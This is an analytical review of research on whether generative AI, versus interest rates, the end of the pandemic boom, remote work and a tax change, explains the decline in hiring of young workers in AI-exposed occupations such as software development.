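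A change in the ACS may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain most of it. Each respondent stands for a certain number of people, and the Census Bureau revised those weights for 2024 after improving its estimates of immigration. The bureau advises users to compare percentages rather than totals where they can, but the Stanford measure is a change in totals. Counting respondents without weights widens the overall ACS gap to 4.7 points, still far short of 13.2. In education, health and public administration, the unweighted counts still show exposed jobs growing about 11 points faster than the least exposed ones, whereas they grow more slowly in the ADP data.

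For developers, the close match between the ACS and ADP gaps in professional, information and financial services matters more, because those sectors include software publishers and computer consultancies. The ACS surveys households, so it counts people at start-ups and small firms that the ADP panel leaves out. If young workers in these sectors had simply moved to such firms, the gap should be much smaller in the ACS than in the ADP data, and it isn't. However, the ACS estimate is imprecise and includes many people who aren't developers.

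The CPS also shows a decline, but a modest one. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, divided occupations into thirds by exposure and averaged the data over 12 months to reduce noise. For workers aged 20 to 24, the most exposed third's share of employment fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, a relative drop of about 5.5%. Even if every lost job had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

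Atkinson and Yamco's data also support the Stanford finding that the decline comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Young workers in AI-exposed jobs did not become more likely to lose their jobs and become unemployed. But since November 2023, the chance that a young person entering the labor force finds an exposed job within the first month has fallen by more than 3 percentage points. Atkinson and Yamco say this does not resemble a typical business cycle, but warn that education or another factor could be responsible. A later Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), goes further and concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

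Grouping graduates by college major lets researchers include those who never enter their intended occupation. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) score each major by the AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates usually take. They estimate that employment among new graduates with the most exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. They attribute part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. This may help explain why the Stanford study finds little change in starting pay, since pay in exposed jobs can hold steady while fewer graduates get those jobs.

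Government employer records provide the strongest support for a gap outside the ADP data. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), another Census Bureau paper, groups jobs by industry and state and ranks the groups by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. This is fairly close to the 15% kept-pace gap in the ADP data to July 2025, even though Tucker uses a narrower age group and classifies jobs by industry rather than occupation. The similar pattern in records covering almost every payroll job makes the Stanford result hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of ADP's clients.

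Tucker finds that a fall in hiring caused most of the decline, and that the link between exposure and weaker early-career employment appears in most sectors. The hiring rate, which is the number of young people hired divided by the number employed, had largely recovered by early 2025, but mainly because fewer young people were employed. A company that employs 100 young people and hires 30 a year has a hiring rate of 30%. If it shrinks to 80 and hires 24 a year, the rate is the same, but it hires six fewer young people each year.

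The timing is harder to explain with AI. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganized their work around it. Some of Tucker's estimates show that employment, hiring and separations began to change around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons, but finds that hiring of young workers still dropped abruptly relative to that of older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT came out.

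## Interest rates, the tech slump or AI: testing the causes

Hiring fell earlier than would be expected if AI were the cause, which is the first reason to consider other explanations. These involve changes that were already under way in 2022 and affected many of the same office jobs.

### Interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make the fullest case for interest rates. Both work for Google, which sells AI. Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, and Iscenko, who is on the same team, leads work on AI and the economy.

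In the Stanford data, almost half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet find it implausible that companies across the country could have judged a new chatbot fit to replace junior staff, reorganized their work and cut hiring within about six months. ChatGPT Enterprise, which promised the data security that companies needed, was not released until August 2023.

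Job postings started falling even earlier. In data from the company Lightcast, vacancies in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates. About 38% of workers in that quintile are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

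They also calculate how much a hiring freeze alone can shrink the youngest age group. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year its employers hire no one and dismiss no one. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size. Job postings fit this account, because junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further. But Tucker's records of actual hires conflict with this account, because hiring of young workers fell relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries.

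In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Their argument relies on estimates by Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate changes affect workers who do easily automated tasks more.

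In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for this rate sensitivity. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles barely changes, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. This is limited evidence about software jobs, because the control is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods. The researchers concede that it may fit knowledge work poorly. It may capture a builder losing customers who can't afford a mortgage but miss a start-up that stops hiring because its investors have withdrawn.

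Tucker tests the same question by industry. *You're (not) Hired* attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025 to unexpected changes in monetary policy through 2023. Highly AI-exposed industries were not especially sensitive to such changes, and the changes don't explain why hiring fell so quickly. This suggests that interest rates contributed but were not the main cause, at least across exposed industries as a whole. Rates could have had a larger effect on software companies that depend on venture capital.

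### The end of the pandemic boom

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, use monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad group of occupations is claiming benefits. Workers in groups more exposed to AI usually have a lower risk than others, and their advantage grew during the pandemic, when many could work from home. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022. In the most exposed groups, the risk rose from a low point early that year, then leveled off near its pre-pandemic level after ChatGPT's release.

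GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022, so an AI tool could in principle have affected programmers before ChatGPT did. But the risk also rose early in office administration, engineering and legal work, where few people would have used Copilot. This is a good argument against AI as the common cause, though it is less conclusive for developers. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk for computer and mathematical workers rose after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing can't rule out a contribution from AI there.

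Frank and colleagues' test of interest rates contradicts the Stanford one. They find a large additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT, but it is no longer significant when they allow the difference between more and less exposed jobs to vary with the Federal Reserve's rate. The results conflict partly because the Stanford control uses each occupation's past sensitivity to rates, while Frank and colleagues use the rate itself. The rate was near zero for most of the pandemic and high afterward, so in their model many other changes that came with the end of the pandemic would look like effects of the rate.

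Unemployment claims also miss graduates who have never had a job. Frank and colleagues therefore examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less successful at getting first jobs highly exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 were at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. The 2021 and 2022 classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a wider problem for graduates.

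One of their results fits the AI explanation better. First jobs more exposed to AI used to pay more, but that premium was about 70% smaller for jobs that began after ChatGPT's release. However, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found work slightly faster after the release, which is hard to reconcile with AI having made those skills worthless. This second result relies on course descriptions from 2017 or earlier.

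Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they study has a pre-trend, and they try to measure how much of the decline reversed the pandemic's effects. With the 2018–2019 average set to zero, the position of young workers in the most exposed jobs relative to those in the least exposed rose to about +13 points by mid-2020, returned to roughly zero by November 2022, and stood at about −17 in June 2026. About 13 points of the 30-point fall from the peak reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took the relative position below its 2018–2019 average.

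The fall continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had stabilized and begun to come down. If the end of a boom were the whole explanation, it should have stopped near zero. This is the best argument against both the pandemic and the interest rate explanations, but it is weaker for developers. The relative position of exposed workers peaked in mid-2020, whereas developer job postings peaked in early 2022. The 13-point rise therefore probably reflects lockdowns, which protected office workers better than others, more than the later boom in tech hiring.

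The fall also did not speed up when ChatGPT came out. Exposed workers lost about 13 points in the two and a half years before its release and 17 in the three and a half years after it. The earlier decline could have been a return to normal and the later one an effect of AI, but the two can't be distinguished by their pace.

### Remote work and the tax change

Remote work is especially hard to separate from AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance, which makes experienced recruits a better investment. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate tests, a two-standard-deviation increase in either AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by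 2025. When both are tested together, the remote work effect remains and the AI effect mostly disappears. In the Stanford data, by contrast, controlling for remote work narrows the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points, and a similar pattern appears in jobs that people can't do from home. AI exposure and suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77 across occupations, and developers are near the top of both, so these scores are a poor way to distinguish between the two causes for developers. Lambert and Schindler's better evidence is that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) reports that New York Fed economists also think remote work has contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties, though AI may matter more in future.

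The 2022 tax change may also have eliminated some developer jobs, but the two studies Crane and Soto cite disagree about whether companies cut research spending in response.

### Coders compared with their industries

A slump confined to technology companies should hurt their accountants and sales staff as well as their developers. Crane and Soto use this idea to separate problems affecting coders' whole industries from problems specific to coders. They estimate what coder employment would have been if it had grown at the same rate as other employment in each industry, then compare that estimate with actual coder employment.

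Suppose software companies employ 600 coders and banks employ 400. Over a year, the number of other staff falls 5% at software companies and rises 5% at banks. The prediction for coders is:

600 × 0.95 + 400 × 1.05 = 570 + 420 = 990

If only 960 coders still have jobs, the total has fallen by 40. Changes in the two industries account for 10 of the 40. The other 30 are specific to coders, so a general slump at software companies can't explain them.

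In the Current Population Survey, coder employment grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterward. Crane and Soto still find a slowdown of about 3.2 percentage points a year after subtracting the growth they would expect from the industries that employ coders. Jobs least exposed to AI show no consistent slowdown of this kind. Crane and Soto calculate that there would be roughly 500,000 more coder jobs without the slowdown, but they do not claim that AI eliminated that many. Some people who would have become coders will have found other good jobs.

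The slowdown appears both in industries that employ many coders and in those that employ few, so it isn't limited to technology companies. The finding is more sensitive to how coders are defined. When Crane and Soto make the group counted as coders about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates remain negative, but about half lose statistical significance.

The method also can't rule out every cause other than AI. The tax change raised the cost of developers specifically. A company short of money might cancel new software projects while keeping the staff who run its existing business. One that hired too many developers during the pandemic might now cut developer hiring more than other hiring. Because the study covers coders of all ages, it can't show whether beginners fared worse.

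The timing of changes in coder employment is easier to reconcile with AI than the fall in job postings. The gap between actual and predicted employment widened substantially only in mid-2024, after companies had had time to try the tools. A statistical test for sudden changes puts the break in June 2022 instead, but Crane and Soto think the test probably fails to separate the end of the pandemic from ChatGPT's arrival.

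Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a similar date in February 2026. When they controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier declines, and they attributed the steep drop in young developers' employment to several causes. Corrected data have since reduced the firm-adjusted estimates, but the estimates still make AI a more plausible cause of the losses after 2023 than of those in the first year.

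### Firms that adopted AI

None of these tests shows whether the companies that cut hiring were using AI. In a 2025 study of résumés and job postings, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tried to find out by identifying firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, junior employment declined at these firms because they hired more slowly, not because more juniors left or were promoted. The relative decline began in 2023, but Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in the study's overall data had been flattening relative to senior employment since mid-2022. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring.

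*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, slides from July 2026) is the most direct test so far, and it avoids much of this problem. It follows 5,425 customers of GitHub Enterprise, a service that large organizations use to manage their code. Raymond is at MIT and Dillon is at Microsoft Research. Microsoft owns GitHub, which gave them access to records of which firms bought Copilot and when. They combine these records with LinkedIn work histories from January 2021 to June 2025.

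In a simple comparison, software engineering employment was 1.8% higher after firms adopted Copilot, relative to firms that hadn't. This difference may not be an effect of Copilot, because the adopters were already expanding faster. Their software engineering staff grew 15.6% between 2021 and 2022, before the business version of Copilot went on sale, compared with 10.3% at the firms that did not adopt it. Growth can lead to adoption as well as result from it, since a company that is enlarging its engineering team has more reason to buy tools for it.

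Raymond and Dillon therefore use the timing of firms' GitHub contract reviews, which has little to do with growth. Large firms buy software through procurement departments, and these reviews give GitHub a chance to sell them Copilot. The firms had agreed on the review dates before Copilot's business launch in January 2023. A firm with a review in February was likely to get Copilot earlier than a similar firm with a review in October, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

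Twelve months after a review, the share of firms with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Technical hiring was 0.087 lower in logarithms, or about 8%. That is an average over all the firms, including the roughly four-fifths whose adoption the review did not change. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the firms that adopted because of the review must account for the whole fall:

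effect on log hiring = −0.087 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.45

change in hiring = e^(−0.45) − 1 ≈ −0.36, or a 36% fall

The table shows the estimates for firms that adopted Copilot because of their review date.

| New hires | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −36% | −65% to −3% |
| Software engineers | −35% | −67% to −0.4% |
| Junior software engineers | −45% | −85% to −1% |

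"Junior" here means early-career and entry-level staff with about five years of potential experience, a broader group than the Stanford study's 22- to 25-year-olds. The estimated fall in software hiring was larger for junior than for senior staff, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Neither total nor junior hiring changed detectably among systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code.

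That contrast is some of the best evidence that Copilot was responsible, because a general hiring freeze should have affected both kinds of engineer. Raymond and Dillon then used a language model to estimate from job descriptions how much of each role consisted of writing, testing and documenting code. Hiring fell more in combinations of role and seniority that involved more coding. Once they accounted for this, being junior made no detectable further difference. Their results therefore suggest that AI reduces hiring of juniors whose work is largely coding, rather than of inexperienced people in general.

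Evidence from other occupations supports the central assumption. Contract reviews had no detectable effect on the hiring of accountants or financial analysts, whose work is exposed to AI in general but not to Copilot. The evidence from accountants is weaker because one measure of their hiring was already on a different trend before the reviews.

Raymond and Dillon find no detectable change in separations, which is consistent with the Stanford finding that the damage comes through reduced hiring. They also detect no change in total technical headcount after 12 months. This is compatible with the fall in hiring because new hires in a single year are only part of a firm's staff, and most firms' adoption did not depend on the review, so any effect on average headcount would be small and hard to detect.

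The size of the effect is very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from a barely noticeable fall in junior software hiring to an almost complete stop. GitHub contracts last about a year on average, so few firms can still have been waiting for their first review 12 months after the earliest reviews. This probably limits the precision of the comparison.

The firms are also large and old, averaging 8,292 workers and 47 years in business, so start-ups may have responded differently. The estimates apply only to firms that a review prompted to adopt Copilot, and firms that would have bought it anyway may have used it to expand. Some of the people these firms did not hire may have found jobs at other companies or in other roles, so a 45% fall in junior hiring at adopting firms does not mean a 45% fall across the country. Raymond and Dillon describe their results as early effects over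 2023 and 2024, before Claude Code and similar agents were on sale.
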